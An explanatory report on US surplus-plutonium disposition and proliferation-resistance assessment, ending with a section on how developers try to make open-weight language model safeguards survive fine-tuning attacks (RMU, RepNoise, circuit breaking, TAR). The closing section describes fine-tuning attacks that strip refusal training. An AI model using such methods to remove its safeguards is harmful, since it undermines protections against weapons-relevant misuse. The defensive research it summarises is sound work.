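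In this design, radioactive material surrounds the plutonium but is not mixed with it, so the panel had to consider whether thieves could separate the two on site. Specialists at Sandia National Laboratories had found that knowledgeable attackers might be able to do so with an earlier version. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which led the design work, replied that its newer version was highly resistant. Some of the Sandia team briefly reviewed the newer version and saw improvements, but they too concluded that only further analysis and tests could establish high confidence. The panel could say only that the design's resistance to separation was somewhere between comparable to that of spent fuel and much worse.

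It made compliance depend on the results of such tests and on making any later processing of the plutonium easier to detect, for example with chemical markers. The radiation barrier was also uncertain. The caesium for the glass was supposed to come from military waste at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, but the extraction process had failed, and a replacement was not expected to supply any before about 2010.

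### The mixed-oxide project fails

According to the National Academies, the US government planned in 2000 to use both MOX and immobilisation, then dropped immobilisation in 2002, leaving only MOX. Meanwhile, the United States and Russia had signed the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement, under which each would dispose of at least 34 tonnes of plutonium. In 2010 they revised it so that both countries would use their 34 tonnes as MOX fuel in reactors. The panel had found that the US method met the standard.

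The United States began building a plant at Savannah River to make the fuel. By the mid-2010s the work was well behind schedule, costs had risen sharply, and no commercial power plant had formally agreed to take the fuel. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency responsible for the project, put the cost of building and operating the plant at $50 billion, according to the Exchange Monitor's *Weapons Complex Monitor Vol. 30 No. 16*. That was on top of the about $5 billion it had already spent. The government cancelled the project in 2018.

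Its replacement was a plan to dilute the plutonium with an inert material and bury it at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), a repository in a salt bed more than 600 metres below New Mexico. An independent estimate put the cost for 34 tonnes at $18.2 billion, with burial finishing in 2049. Congress asked the National Academies to review the plan, and in 2020 their committee concluded that it was technically viable if the department could resolve several problems, such as competition for space at WIPP and the need to sustain the work for three decades.

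The committee also found that diluted plutonium does not meet the spent fuel standard. It has no radiation barrier, and WIPP's licensing rules require waste to remain retrievable even after the site closes, so the United States could dig the plutonium up and reprocess it. Others with enough mining expertise and resources might be able to do the same. A deep salt bed offers far better protection than a vault, but it is still an extrinsic barrier, and the panel argued in 2000 that extrinsic barriers should not count toward meeting the standard.

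Still, the case for dilution was reasonable. The 2000 panel had warned that delay carries risks, and the government had spent billions on a MOX plant it never finished. A weaker form that the government can produce may reduce the danger more than a better one it never completes. But dilution was also slow. The department had processed only 52 kg by September 2019, and the programme's first shipment reached WIPP in 2022.

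Dilution also put the United States at odds with the agreement, which did not recognise it as a disposal method. Russia suspended its participation in 2016 and withdrew in October 2025. A 2016 Russian presidential decree forbids any military use of the plutonium the agreement covered. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025), the decree appears to remain in force, though its legal status is unclear.

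### Surplus plutonium as a resource

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to halt dilution, except where it had legal obligations to South Carolina, and to offer surplus plutonium to industry for reactor fuel. That October the department invited companies to apply for 19.7 tonnes. Only about 7.1 tonnes of this is weapons-grade, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *US Department of Energy makes plutonium available to industry* (2025), though news reports often describe all of it that way. The department may still send some of the material back for dilution.

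The Department of Energy selected Exodys Energy, Flibe Energy, Oklo, SHINE Technologies and Standard Nuclear to negotiate for surplus plutonium, and negotiations began on 27 May 2026. In June, it described the plutonium as a costly liability that could become an energy asset (Department of Energy, 2026). The companies would submit plans for security and safeguards and pay for the facilities that process the plutonium. Supporters hope the programme will ease a shortage of fuel for new types of reactor. The American Nuclear Society's *DOE selects five companies to negotiate receipt of surplus U.S. plutonium* says the programme could help with both the cost and the supply of such fuel.

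The critics mainly worry about proliferation. Clarke reports in *U.S. Selects Companies for Controversial Plutonium Transfer* (2026) that three Democratic members of Congress accused the government of discouraging reprocessing abroad while embracing it at home. Ernest Moniz, a former energy secretary, warned that plutonium fuels could encourage countries without nuclear weapons to develop technologies that are also useful for making them. According to *Public Interest Groups Warn National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) on Plutonium Giveaway* (nuclear-news, 2026), the South Carolina Environmental Law Project demanded a public environmental review in September 2026 and raised the possibility of legal action.

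By early December 2026, none of the five companies appeared to have signed a final agreement. In November, the government chose eight projects to share up to $50 million for related research on transuranic fuels, which contain plutonium and similar heavy elements, according to World Nuclear News' *Next-generation fuel projects get US federal funding* (2026).

The spent fuel standard no longer seems to govern US policy in practice, although the government does not appear to have formally withdrawn it. The Department of Energy did not mention the standard in the June announcement, and the protections it promised there (binding safeguards, continuous monitoring and independent oversight) are all extrinsic barriers.

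The new programme could still produce material that meets the standard. If a company uses the plutonium in a reactor and leaves it in the spent fuel, the result may resemble the MOX that the panel approved, depending on the size of the fuel items and how long they spend in the reactor. Standard CANDU fuel failed on both points. But the administration also wants to revive reprocessing, and CSIS's *Pitting Nuclear Modernization Against Powering AI* describes plans for a privately operated plant that would reprocess spent fuel from commercial reactors. If companies also reprocessed the fuel made from surplus plutonium, they would remove the barriers that the reactor had added.

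## Can proliferation resistance be measured, and have redesigned fuels achieved it?

People who want to reprocess spent fuel have often promised to do it without making plutonium easier to misuse. Some propose processes that never yield pure plutonium, and others propose fuels whose plutonium would be less useful in a weapon. Since the 1970s, analysts have developed several methods for testing such promises. They can use these methods to compare fuel cycles (everything that happens to nuclear fuel, from mining to disposal or reuse), but not to certify one as safe. US national laboratories studied a range of redesigned reprocessing schemes and found none good enough to justify weaker IAEA safeguards or physical security.

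### What counts as resistance

The IAEA's definition of proliferation resistance dates from an international workshop in Como, Italy, in 2002. It covers the diversion or undeclared production of nuclear material, and the misuse of technology, by a state seeking nuclear weapons. A system's resistance depends on its technical design, how people run it, institutional arrangements and IAEA safeguards. These include both intrinsic and extrinsic barriers, so the composition of a system's fuel is not enough to establish its resistance.

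Scherer, Ardhammar and colleagues (2023), in *Updating and Enhancing the INPRO Proliferation Resistance Methodology for Better Sustainability Assessments*, explain how the IAEA's INPRO programme turns this into a checklist. The latest version has 11 criteria, down from 17. They include the state's treaty commitments, the attractiveness of its materials and plants, and how easily the IAEA can inspect them. A state with attractive material can still pass if it takes additional protective measures. The checklist doesn't cover secret plants, because it applies only to material and facilities that the state has declared to the IAEA.

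Specialists distinguish proliferation resistance from physical protection, which concerns theft and sabotage by terrorists or other outsiders. Confusing the two can make a claim sound stronger than it is. Radiation hinders thieves more than it hinders a state, so a process can be better protected against theft but hardly more resistant to proliferation. Bathke, Ebbinghaus and colleagues (2009) complained in *The Attractiveness of Materials in Advanced Nuclear Fuel Cycles* that everyday usage had nearly lost the distinction.

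Proliferation risk differs from proliferation resistance because it depends on the country, so two countries with identical plants could pose very different risks. According to the National Research Council's *Improving the Assessment of the Proliferation Risk of Nuclear Fuel Cycles* (2013), analysts who try to define it combine the likelihood that a state will try to get weapons by a given route, its chance of success and the consequences.

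### Six measures

The best-developed method comes from the Generation IV International Forum, through which several countries cooperate on future reactors. Its working group, which began in 2002, set out six measures of proliferation resistance. The Forum's *Evaluation Methodology for Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection* (2011) defines them roughly as follows.

| Measure | What analysts estimate |
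|---|---|
| Technical difficulty | The technical sophistication and handling capability a state would need to overcome the barriers |
| Cost | The money and staff it would have to commit |
| Time | The shortest time in which it could overcome the barriers |
| Material type | How useful the material would be in a nuclear explosive |
| Detection probability | The overall chance that someone would detect the attempt |
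| Detection resource efficiency | How efficiently inspectors could use their staff, equipment and money |

Analysts begin an assessment by defining the threat, which covers what an imagined state wants, what it is capable of and how it would proceed. The state might divert declared material or misuse a declared plant, either secretly or openly, or it might build a secret plant. The analysts then divide the nuclear system into parts, such as a fuel store or a reprocessing line, and list what the state could use in each. From this they work out pathways, sequences of actions that would get the state what it wants. They estimate the six measures for each pathway and compare the results.

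The same plant can do well on one pathway and badly on another. If a state removes small amounts of plutonium over several years, the chance of detection is very important, and a design that makes the material easy to track helps a great deal. If the state instead expels the inspectors and seizes its whole stock, everyone knows at once. The time it needs to finish a weapon then matters most, because that is how long other countries have to respond.

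The forum's analysts judge how well the system would hold up if a state tried any of this. They do not estimate how likely a state is to try. They can begin while a design is still a rough sketch and add detail as it develops, so engineers can change the layout before construction.

The method gives each measure one of five grades but does not combine the grades into a total, according to the UK National Nuclear Laboratory's *Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection*. The laboratory wanted a single ranking for decisions about Britain's plutonium, so it built its own method on the forum's measures. This method combines a value for the amount and quality of the weapons-usable material with a value for its accessibility. Its rankings agreed well with those from other methods. In the laboratory's experience, accessibility mattered most and material quality was secondary.

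The laboratory cautioned that such rankings show only relative risk, and it did not think it sensible to set a pass mark. It also found the experts' discussion in reaching agreed scores more useful than the scores.

### What policymakers made of it

In 2013 a committee of the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, reviewed six assessment methods, including the forum's, and judged the basic approach sound. The methods' results agreed with one another and with what specialists already believed, for instance that barriers are weakest at enrichment and reprocessing.

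They were much less satisfied with how the assessments were carried out. Every method relies on expert judgement, but none of the six documented how its experts were chosen, and most did not explain how the analysts had questioned them. Few analysts had tested how much the results depended on the experts' assumptions. Once the judgements are converted to scores and combined, the result can look like the output of an objective model, even though it still rests on judgement.

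Some of the difficulty would remain even if the analysts did everything right. A new fuel cycle may be 20 or 30 years from use, so nobody knows which country will run it or how the plant will be laid out. The committee noted that even the routing of pipes can make diversion easier. States that want weapons also change their plans when they meet an obstacle, and there are too few past cases for good statistics. By contrast, researchers who test tamper resistance in AI models can run the attacks themselves.

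The committee asked for examples of these methods influencing US policy and received two. One concerned the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership, the George W. Bush administration's programme to revive reprocessing. Government analysts used the forum's method to compare fuel cycles with and without recycling. They found risks and benefits in each and did not identify a preferred option. In a draft environmental study prepared in parallel, the Department of Energy nevertheless named recycling as its preference.

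In the other example, an assessment did affect policy. South Korea wanted US consent to treat spent fuel of US origin by pyroprocessing, a form of reprocessing that uses electricity and high temperatures. US officials had at first decided that pyroprocessing did not count as reprocessing. Then a 2008 assessment found a negligible difference in proliferation resistance between pyroprocessing and PUREX, the standard method, which produces separated plutonium. The US government cited the finding in arguing for a stricter policy. South Korea disputed the change, and the two countries began a ten-year joint study.

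Officials told the committee that they distrusted a single combined score, worried that it would limit their choices, and feared that people would read "resistant" as "proof", as they often do. The National Academy's panel on the spent fuel standard had preferred judgement to a formula for similar reasons. The committee recommended against a new research programme on the methods. It wanted the government to agree on a few broad questions, ask them early in a technology's development and return to them as the design developed. It also warned that a highly motivated and technically capable state could still overcome the barriers.

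### A measure for the material alone

Most claims about redesigned fuel depend on material type, one of the forum's six measures. Charles Bathke of Los Alamos National Laboratory and colleagues at three US laboratories developed a figure of merit for this measure at the Department of Energy's request. It rates how attractive a material would be to someone who already had it in metal form and wanted to make a nuclear explosive.

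The figure combines a material's critical mass, heat output and radiation. Critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction, affects how large a device would have to be. Heat makes a device harder to build and keep, and radiation makes the material harder to acquire and handle. Bathke and colleagues compared each property with a benchmark that specialists already accepted, such as the boundary between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium. For radiation, they chose a level about five times the usual threshold for self-protection.

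A second version also counts the neutrons the material emits by itself, because they can make a simple weapon's yield unreliable. That matters only to a few less advanced states that insist on a dependable high yield. A terrorist group would regard almost any nuclear explosion as a success, and a technically advanced state could work around the problem. Bathke and colleagues therefore advised security planners to use the stricter first version, which leaves these neutrons out.

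The results fall into four bands. A weapon-maker would prefer material in the "high" band, but "medium" material is still attractive, and a state could build an effective weapon from it. The "low" and "very low" bands both count as unattractive, but Bathke (2014), in *Material Attractiveness and Why It Is Important*, added that unattractive material may still be usable.

The figure also omits how much material a fuel cycle contains, how well inspectors can track it and how hard it is to reach, which the British laboratory found to be the most important factor. A poor rating therefore does not prove that a whole fuel cycle is worse than its rivals. Weapons specialists at Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore reviewed the figure and agreed that it captured the dominant factors as well as an unclassified measure could, though outsiders have to take some of that on trust.

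The team applied it to the products of several reprocessing schemes and concluded that all of the weapons-usable products needed rigorous IAEA safeguards against diversion by states and the highest level of physical protection against theft. Bathke, Ebbinghaus and colleagues (2012) reached the same conclusion in a later version, which they based on the expectation that the details of weapon design will one day be common knowledge.

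### Denatured plutonium

In 1946 the Acheson-Lilienthal report, a US plan for the international control of atomic energy, proposed that an international authority should run all dangerous nuclear work. Countries could keep some reactors if the fuel was "denatured", meaning mixed with isotopes that made it unsuitable for weapons. The report treated denaturing as a useful obstacle that would need backing from international control. Public accounts were less careful. That April *Time* magazine wrote that denatured plutonium would be "harmless militarily", a claim Bathke later compared with his team's results.

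Uranium-238 can denature other uranium, but chemical processing can separate it from plutonium, so denaturing plutonium requires another plutonium isotope. The usual candidate is plutonium-238, which gives off a lot of heat.

Spent fuel already contains some plutonium-238, and the amount increases the longer the fuel is in the reactor. This isotope makes the plutonium less attractive. But on the stricter version of the figure of merit, the plutonium in ordinary spent fuel is still attractive, and Bathke and colleagues knew of no sustainable source of enough plutonium-238 to make it unattractive.

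Other researchers believe that far smaller additions would be enough. Bathke and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to the choice of adversary. A small addition does bring plutonium into the "low" band on the version of the measure that counts neutrons, but a planner who used that version would be assuming that the only adversaries to worry about are unadvanced states with demanding standards. Bathke and colleagues blamed reliance on that kind of reasoning for the belief that plutonium from power reactors is useless for weapons.

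### The evaluation of 1977 to 1980

India tested a nuclear explosive in 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Presidents Ford and Carter then turned US policy against reprocessing, while France, Britain and others continued it. The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, which the IAEA hosted from 1977 to 1980, brought the two sides together to look for fuel cycles with less proliferation risk. The US government ran its own study in parallel.

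Neither study found a fuel cycle that would stop a determined state. *An Evaluation of the Proliferation Resistant Characteristics of Light Water Reactor Fuel* (Baron, Brown and colleagues, 2004) recounts the American study's conclusions that all fuel cycles carry some risk and that "there is no technical fix". That study also found substantial differences between fuel cycles when countries without nuclear weapons use them, and concluded that technical and institutional features could help. The international study acknowledged the advantages of using fuel once and not reprocessing it.

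In 1978 American and British scientists announced Civex, a process that closely resembles later proposals. It would never purify plutonium enough for a bomb and would keep the fuel too radioactive to handle directly. Lyman (2006) says in *The Global Nuclear Energy Partnership* that the Carter administration welcomed Civex as an idea worth studying and that the international evaluation reviewed it. The General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found that Civex and similar schemes would do little against diversion by states but would protect better against theft by terrorists.

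The evaluation also overestimated how much reprocessing there would be. Its participants expected the world to have separated 885 tonnes of plutonium by 2000, but the actual figure was about 300. Lyman, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, partly credits American opposition. He notes that at least six countries dropped civilian reprocessing plants or plans, and that the United States blocked French sales of plants to Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. Poor economics also held reprocessing back, so it is hard to say how much American opposition achieved by itself. Still, fewer plants meant less separated plutonium, whatever process they would have used.

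### Thorium

Thorium is a metal that cannot sustain a chain reaction, but in a reactor it absorbs neutrons and turns into uranium-233, which can. Thorium's supporters have often presented it as the safe alternative to uranium and plutonium. Bathke quotes a US senator who called thorium nonproliferative, and a 2010 congressional bill that stated an advanced thorium fuel cycle would leave no weapons-usable material in spent fuel.

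The assessment instead found that uranium-233 is about as attractive as weapons-grade plutonium. Defenders point out that it comes with some uranium-232, whose decay products give off penetrating gamma rays, and an Indian official claimed that this makes the uranium unusable for weapons. But Bathke found that uranium-233 from a thorium reactor remains highly attractive even with several times the usual uranium-232 contamination.

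Supporters of thorium fuel have a better argument in denaturing, which means blending uranium-233 with uranium-238. But the added uranium-238 produces plutonium in the reactor, which brings back part of the problem thorium was supposed to avoid. A state with an enrichment plant could also undo the blending. Denatured thorium fuel may well be better than pure uranium-233, but it would still need IAEA safeguards and security guards.

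### UREX+, COEX and pyroprocessing

The Global Nuclear Energy Partnership, announced in February 2006, revived plans for reprocessing and the promise of proliferation resistance. Supplier countries such as the United States would lease fuel to other countries, which would agree not to build their own fuel plants and would return the spent fuel. The suppliers would recycle it by new methods and use the recovered material in fast reactors, which can burn plutonium and other heavy elements efficiently. Clay Sell, the deputy energy secretary, said the United States had stopped reprocessing because the technology of the time separated plutonium.

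Each new method would leave the plutonium mixed with other material. UREX+, a family of American processes, would leave it with some of the other heavy elements in spent fuel. COEX, from the French company Areva, would keep it with uranium. Pyroprocessing leaves it with other heavy elements, some uranium and traces of fission products. Supporters of all three said the mixture would be unattractive or unsuitable for weapons.

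The figure of merit does not support those claims for the main products. Plutonium mixed with the other heavy elements was still attractive, and the pyroprocessing product was about equally attractive. Areva's blend of equal parts plutonium and uranium would need much more uranium to reach the "low" band, although Areva had initially claimed that the blend was unattractive.

Some variants did better. If a UREX+ plant left enough of the lanthanides (a group of fission products) with the plutonium, their heat and radiation would lower the mixture's rating to "low". Bathke accepted that diluting plutonium with uranium or lanthanides brings a real security benefit. But dilution protects only against people who cannot reprocess the mixture further, so it would not stop a state that runs a reprocessing plant.

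The Department of Energy conceded part of the point in 2006, when it told Congress that the UREX+ plutonium mixture "would not meet the self-protection standard of spent fuel" and would therefore need stringent safeguards and physical protection. Lyman estimated that one version of the product would give off less than 1 rem per hour at one metre, under a hundredth of the usual self-protection threshold. He expected the version with lanthanides to give off between 15 and 100 rem per hour, still below the threshold.

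Lyman also thought the programme's logic was contradictory, because it restricted reprocessing to trustworthy countries, which would not need a resistant process, and there was less reason to keep the process from everyone else if it really was resistant. Officials replied privately that the new methods were meant to protect against terrorists, which concerns physical protection. The mixture might make theft somewhat harder, but Lyman saw no evidence that the difference was significant.

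The most substantial defence of UREX came from Baron and colleagues, an international committee that advised the Department of Energy. They accepted that there was no technical fix, but argued that UREX could still bring "a major nonproliferation advance". They reasoned that without reprocessing, spent fuel keeps accumulating and its plutonium remains available to later generations. Recycling would expose plutonium for a while but eventually reduce the total to a small, steady amount. Averaged over time, a well-designed fuel cycle might be about as resistant as the spent fuel standard requires.

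The figure of merit cannot be used to refute this argument, because it rates a sample of material and does not count the total. But the argument depends on a large recycling industry working as planned for decades while plutonium moves between plants. A country that stopped halfway would have the exposed plutonium without the intended reduction. The committee said its conclusion held only if research then at laboratory scale succeeded. One of its nine members worked for BNFL, which ran Britain's reprocessing plants.

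The two sides also disagreed about inspections. Baron and colleagues wanted to keep neptunium, another heavy element, with the plutonium because it has a radioactive decay product that monitoring equipment can follow. Lyman replied that extra radioactive elements make it harder to measure how much plutonium is present. Both can be right, because a tracer helps inspectors notice that material has moved, but they also need to know whether all of it arrived.

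Lyman worried most about the example the United States would set. Soon after the announcement, Areva said it intended to develop reprocessing plants for export, perhaps to a dozen countries, and an Areva official said the American programme had improved the prospects. In 2009 the Obama administration dropped the plan for domestic reprocessing, so nobody found out how the new methods would perform at full scale.

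### Recycled metallic fuel

More recently, Goddard and Chirayath (2025) defended denaturing in *Lightbridge nuclear fuel recycling to strengthen nuclear nonproliferation*, a study of a uranium-zirconium metal fuel that the US company Lightbridge is developing. The fuel starts with uranium enriched to just under 20 per cent and stays in the reactor long enough to produce several times as much energy per tonne as ordinary fuel. The uranium left at the end contains a good deal of uranium-236, which is normally unwanted because it absorbs neutrons. They propose recovering this uranium, enriching it again and putting it back into a reactor, where some of the uranium-236 would turn into plutonium-238.

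The researchers simulated one fuel rod and calculated that, after the second use, its plutonium would contain many times the usual share of plutonium-238. The share was largest in the metallic fuel. Their abstract concludes that the plutonium would be unattractive and impractical for a weapon.

Their own table is less clear-cut. The plutonium falls in the "low" band on the version of the figure of merit that accounts for neutrons, but so does plutonium from ordinary spent fuel. On the stricter version, which Bathke and colleagues recommend, the plutonium is in the "medium" band, which means attractive, though the metallic fuel is only just inside that band.

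Goddard and Chirayath reply that the figure uses a logarithmic scale, so a small change in the rating can stand for a large change in the material. They also cite other models in which plutonium becomes unusable at a much lower share of plutonium-238 than Bathke's team assumed. They acknowledge that it is hard for anyone to say with certainty that a material cannot be used, because relevant information is classified. Together, the results are good evidence that this plutonium would be considerably worse for a weapon-maker than ordinary reactor plutonium, but weak evidence that it would be useless.

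The scheme would also need a reprocessing plant and an enrichment plant, the two kinds of facility that cause the most concern. Goddard and Chirayath are as sceptical as Bathke about chemical mixing. They chose to change the isotopes because they think a proliferator could undo chemical and physical changes without significant difficulty.

### The new American projects

Several US companies now make claims much like those of 2006. Axios' *Three CEOs who see opportunities in nuclear waste* (2025) reports that Oklo had announced a $1.68 billion recycling plant in Tennessee, Curio had worked with national laboratories on small-scale demonstrations, and SHINE Technologies had signed an agreement with the French company Orano to develop pilot programmes. Energy Central's *Can startup Curio launch the country's first nuclear fuel recycling facility?* reports that the Department of Energy gave five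 companies, including these three, a total of $19 million in February 2026.

Curio says that its process avoids proliferation hazards because it does not produce pure plutonium. Exodys Energy, one of the companies negotiating for surplus weapons plutonium, makes a related claim. Yurman, who writes about the nuclear industry, describes its plan as a mixed stream of heavy elements "that never separates plutonium", with plutonium that has become "denatured". In 1946 that word meant changing the plutonium's isotopes. If Exodys denatures plutonium by mixing it with other elements, it is using the word for a weaker barrier, which chemical processing can remove. The surplus plutonium on offer has also already been separated.

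Bathke and colleagues did not assess these companies' processes, so their results do not settle whether any particular product is attractive. They show that avoiding pure plutonium is not enough to make a product unattractive. A company would also have to show what its mixture contains, how much work it would take to extract the plutonium, and how well inspectors could account for it.

Outsiders can currently check little of this. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission redacted Oklo's entire project plan at the company's request, and the results of Curio's laboratory tests are confidential on security grounds, according to *Trump's nuclear 'renaissance' rests on risky plan for radioactive waste*. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full description of a reprocessing plant could help a proliferator, but it means the public has to rely on the companies' claims that their processes are proliferation-resistant.

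The size of the plants makes accounting especially important. Curio has begun the licensing process for a plant that would handle up to 4,000 tonnes of spent fuel a year. At 11 to 12 kg of plutonium per tonne, that is about 46 tonnes of plutonium, or more than 5,000 of the IAEA's significant quantities. If operators could measure the yearly flow only to within 1 per cent (an illustrative figure, not an estimate for Curio's plant), the uncertainty would be about 460 kg, or more than 50 significant quantities. Mixing plutonium with other elements would not reduce that uncertainty.

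Supporters reply that monitoring has improved. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) argues that near-real-time monitoring and recovering plutonium alongside other materials can together greatly reduce the danger of diversion. It adds that reactors would destroy plutonium now in storage, that past proliferators overwhelmingly got their material in other ways, and that America's rivals already reprocess despite American restraint.

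The point about past proliferators is broadly right, but it is less reassuring about the spread of reprocessing technology. Lyman notes that Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan said in the 1970s that they wanted reprocessing plants for civilian purposes but intended them for secret military programmes. If American companies succeed, other governments will have a stronger case for having their own plants, and near-real-time monitoring will protect those plants only while each government lets inspectors in.

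## How do developers try to make model safeguards survive fine-tuning?

Developers of open-weight models have no inspectors to rely on, so they need tamper-resistant safeguards. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to build them, and *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) sorts fifteen of these into two strategies. Most try to make harmful training ineffective, while a few let the training work but cause it to ruin the model. The safeguards' developers often reported encouraging results from their own first tests, but later tests by outsiders have been much less encouraging.

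### Why refusal training was never meant for this

Developers first used refusal training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, in products that ran on their own servers. Attackers could enter any prompt but could not change the weights, so developers concentrated on preventing jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a refusal. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) points out that open-weight models often use the same safeguards. Refusal training rewards a model for refusing with its current weights, not for continuing to refuse after someone changes them.

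Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, cite earlier findings that safety mechanisms occupy a small share of a model's weights and mostly bypass harmful capabilities rather than remove them. More safety training of the same kind does not help. They trained a version of Meta's Llama 2 to refuse 10,000 harmful questions, then attacked it by fine-tuning it on harmful examples. An automated classifier scored the model's harmfulness at 0.05 before the attacks. After each attack, the score rose to about 0.75, which was slightly worse than for the same model without the extra training, and in one case much worse.

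Rosati and colleagues want a defence to meet four conditions. It should greatly increase the number of training steps an attack needs, preserve the model's ordinary abilities, work even when the attacker trains on harmful examples the developer did not have, and still allow harmless fine-tuning. A defence must meet all four, because a developer could meet the first by replacing the weights with random numbers, which would make the model useless.

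Tamirisa and colleagues assumed an attacker who could run 1,000 to 5,000 fine-tuning steps. Someone with a large fraction of the computing power used for pretraining could instead train a new model without safeguards.

### Scrambling what the model knows

As a model processes text, each layer of its network passes the next a long list of numbers, called activations, that represent the text. Some defences try to scramble the activations that dangerous text produces, so that later layers cannot turn them into a useful answer.

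*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early method of this kind, called CUT and also known as RMU. It also introduced WMDP, a public multiple-choice test that is now the usual proxy for weapons-relevant knowledge. The questions cover biology, chemistry and computer security, and test knowledge close to the dangerous material without revealing that material. The first version had 4,157 questions and a later one had 3,668.

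In its first published form, the method works as follows.

1. The developer gives the original model two short prompts. One tells it that it is a novice in a dangerous subject, and the other that it is an expert. Subtracting the expert activations from the novice ones gives a direction, *h*, that points from expertise towards ignorance.
2. The developer trains the model on dangerous text, *x*, and pushes its activations in that direction.
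3. The developer also trains it on ordinary text, *y*, and keeps those activations close to what they were.

Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from what the developer wants. Here the loss is

‖new(*x*) − (old(*x*) + *c*·*h*)‖² + *α*·‖new(*y*) − old(*y*)‖²

where "old" and "new" are the activations of the original and the retrained model, *c* sets how hard to push, and *α* sets how much weight to give to preserving everything else. Li and colleagues changed the weights in only three layers, which kept the method cheap enough for a model with 34 billion weights.

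On Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, the method cut the score on WMDP's biology questions from 65.5 to 29.3 per cent, where guessing gives 25. Li and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read the answers from the activations, which did little better than chance. In a small test on the larger model, an automated jailbreak still produced only gibberish after 2,500 attempts to improve its prompt, whereas it broke the original model in fewer than 50. Li and colleagues took these results as evidence that the method had removed the knowledge rather than hidden it.

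None of these tests changed the model's weights, so the results were good evidence that unlearning resists jailbreaks but little evidence of whether it survives fine-tuning. Li and colleagues had mainly closed models in mind, whose developers could use unlearning to remove dangerous knowledge before offering the model to customers.

Zephyr lost little general ability. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 58.5 to 57.0 per cent, and its conversation score from 7.33 to 7.20. The larger model lost more, about four points on MMLU and half a point in conversation. The worst damage was to harmless subjects close to the dangerous ones. Zephyr kept most of its knowledge of college biology but lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. Li and colleagues suggested giving virologists and security professionals private access to the original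 model. That would help approved users, but not anyone who relied on the open-weight version.

Representation Noising, or RepNoise, came out two months later and was designed for attackers who have the weights. Rosati and colleagues argued that making harmful answers unlikely is not enough. Information about a harmful request can survive in the inner layers even when it no longer reaches the output, and fine-tuning can then reconnect the two. If the inner layers lose the information, the output cannot contain it either.

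Their loss has three parts:

*ordinary loss* + *α*·*noise loss* − *β*·*harmful loss*

The first part of the training loss keeps the model good at harmless tasks. The second pushes the activations for harmful text towards random noise, layer by layer. The third is subtracted, so training makes the model worse at predicting harmful answers.

Rosati and colleagues attacked the defended Llama 2 with up to 10,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs. The defended model then scored 0.12 to 0.13 for harmfulness, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the undefended model. The defence also worked against kinds of harm left out of its training, such as violent crime, as long as the examples came from the same dataset. When the researchers stopped the method from changing the first ten layers, the protection disappeared, which supports their view that a defence has to reach deep into the network.

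RepNoise lowered the model's scores on standard tests of ability by at most two percentage points, and the model learned harmless new tasks as well as before. But the developer needs pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same questions, which are expensive to collect, and has to choose the settings carefully. Rosati and colleagues also reported that stronger attacks or harmful questions from a different dataset could still defeat the method. The second weakness matters more in practice, because a developer cannot know what data an attacker will use.

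### Disturbing the model from within

Circuit breaking, which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, also changes activations. Developers train the model so that its activations for a harmful request are at right angles to its original ones. The new activations have no component in the old direction, so the computation that used to lead to a harmful answer breaks down. CRL, a later variant, also teaches the model to keep different kinds of representation apart.

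Circuit breaking did little damage to fluency. Tamirisa and colleagues measured a conversation score of 8.0 for a circuit-broken Llama 3, against 8.1 for the original. The circuit-broken model also resisted jailbreaks well, but after fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 84.8 per cent of the time, compared with 72.5 per cent for Llama 3 with ordinary refusal training. Circuit breaking specifies the model's activations at release but has no term for its activations after further training.

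Latent adversarial training works on the activations in a model's inner, or "latent", layers. At each step, developers search for a small change to these activations that makes the model misbehave, then train the model to behave well despite it. The model learns to cope with a range of such changes, including some that no known prompt produces.

The method was also meant to defend against jailbreak prompts. In a test against three automated jailbreaks, it cut their success rates from 95.5 to 55 per cent, from 12 to 6.5 per cent, and from 53.5 to 47 per cent. The search slows each training step because the model has to process the same text several times. Fine-tuning also disturbs activations, so the method could plausibly provide some resistance to it, but a small disturbance poorly approximates thousands of training steps that all push the model in the same direction.

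Vaccine, also from 2024, applies a similar idea to fine-tuning. It disturbs the model's activations while training it to refuse, in the hope that refusals will survive the activation shifts that harmful training causes. In Rosati and colleagues' tests, it helped against the weakest attack but made almost no difference against the others.

### Rehearsing the attack

Tamirisa and colleagues took the more direct approach of attacking the model during training. Their method, TAR ("tampering attack resistance"), begins with an ordinary safeguard. To restrict dangerous knowledge, they push the model's activations for dangerous text towards random values, much as RepNoise does. They then repeat the following cycle several hundred times.

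1. Fine-tune the model on harmful data for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how well the safeguard has held up at several points along the way.
3. Go back to the weights from before the attack and adjust them so that the safeguard would have held up better.
4. In the same adjustment, preserve the model's ordinary abilities.

The problem has two levels because the defender has to optimise against someone who is also optimising. The attacker starts from the published weights, *θ*, and repeatedly takes a step that lowers the loss on harmful examples, *H*:

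*θ*₀ = *θ*,  *θ*ₖ₊₁ = *θ*ₖ − *η*·∇*H*(*θ*ₖ)

Here ∇*H* is the direction in which *H* rises fastest, and *η* is the size of the step. The weights at the end of the attack are *A*(*θ*). The defender then chooses *θ* to

minimise *λ*₁·E[*T*(*A*(*θ*))] + *λ*₂·*R*(*θ*)

*T* is low when the safeguard still works after the attack, and E is the average over many simulated attacks. *R* is low when the model keeps its ordinary abilities before any attack. The numbers *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ set how much each goal counts. The developer looks for weights that are useful as published and that keep the safeguard when an attacker trains them further.

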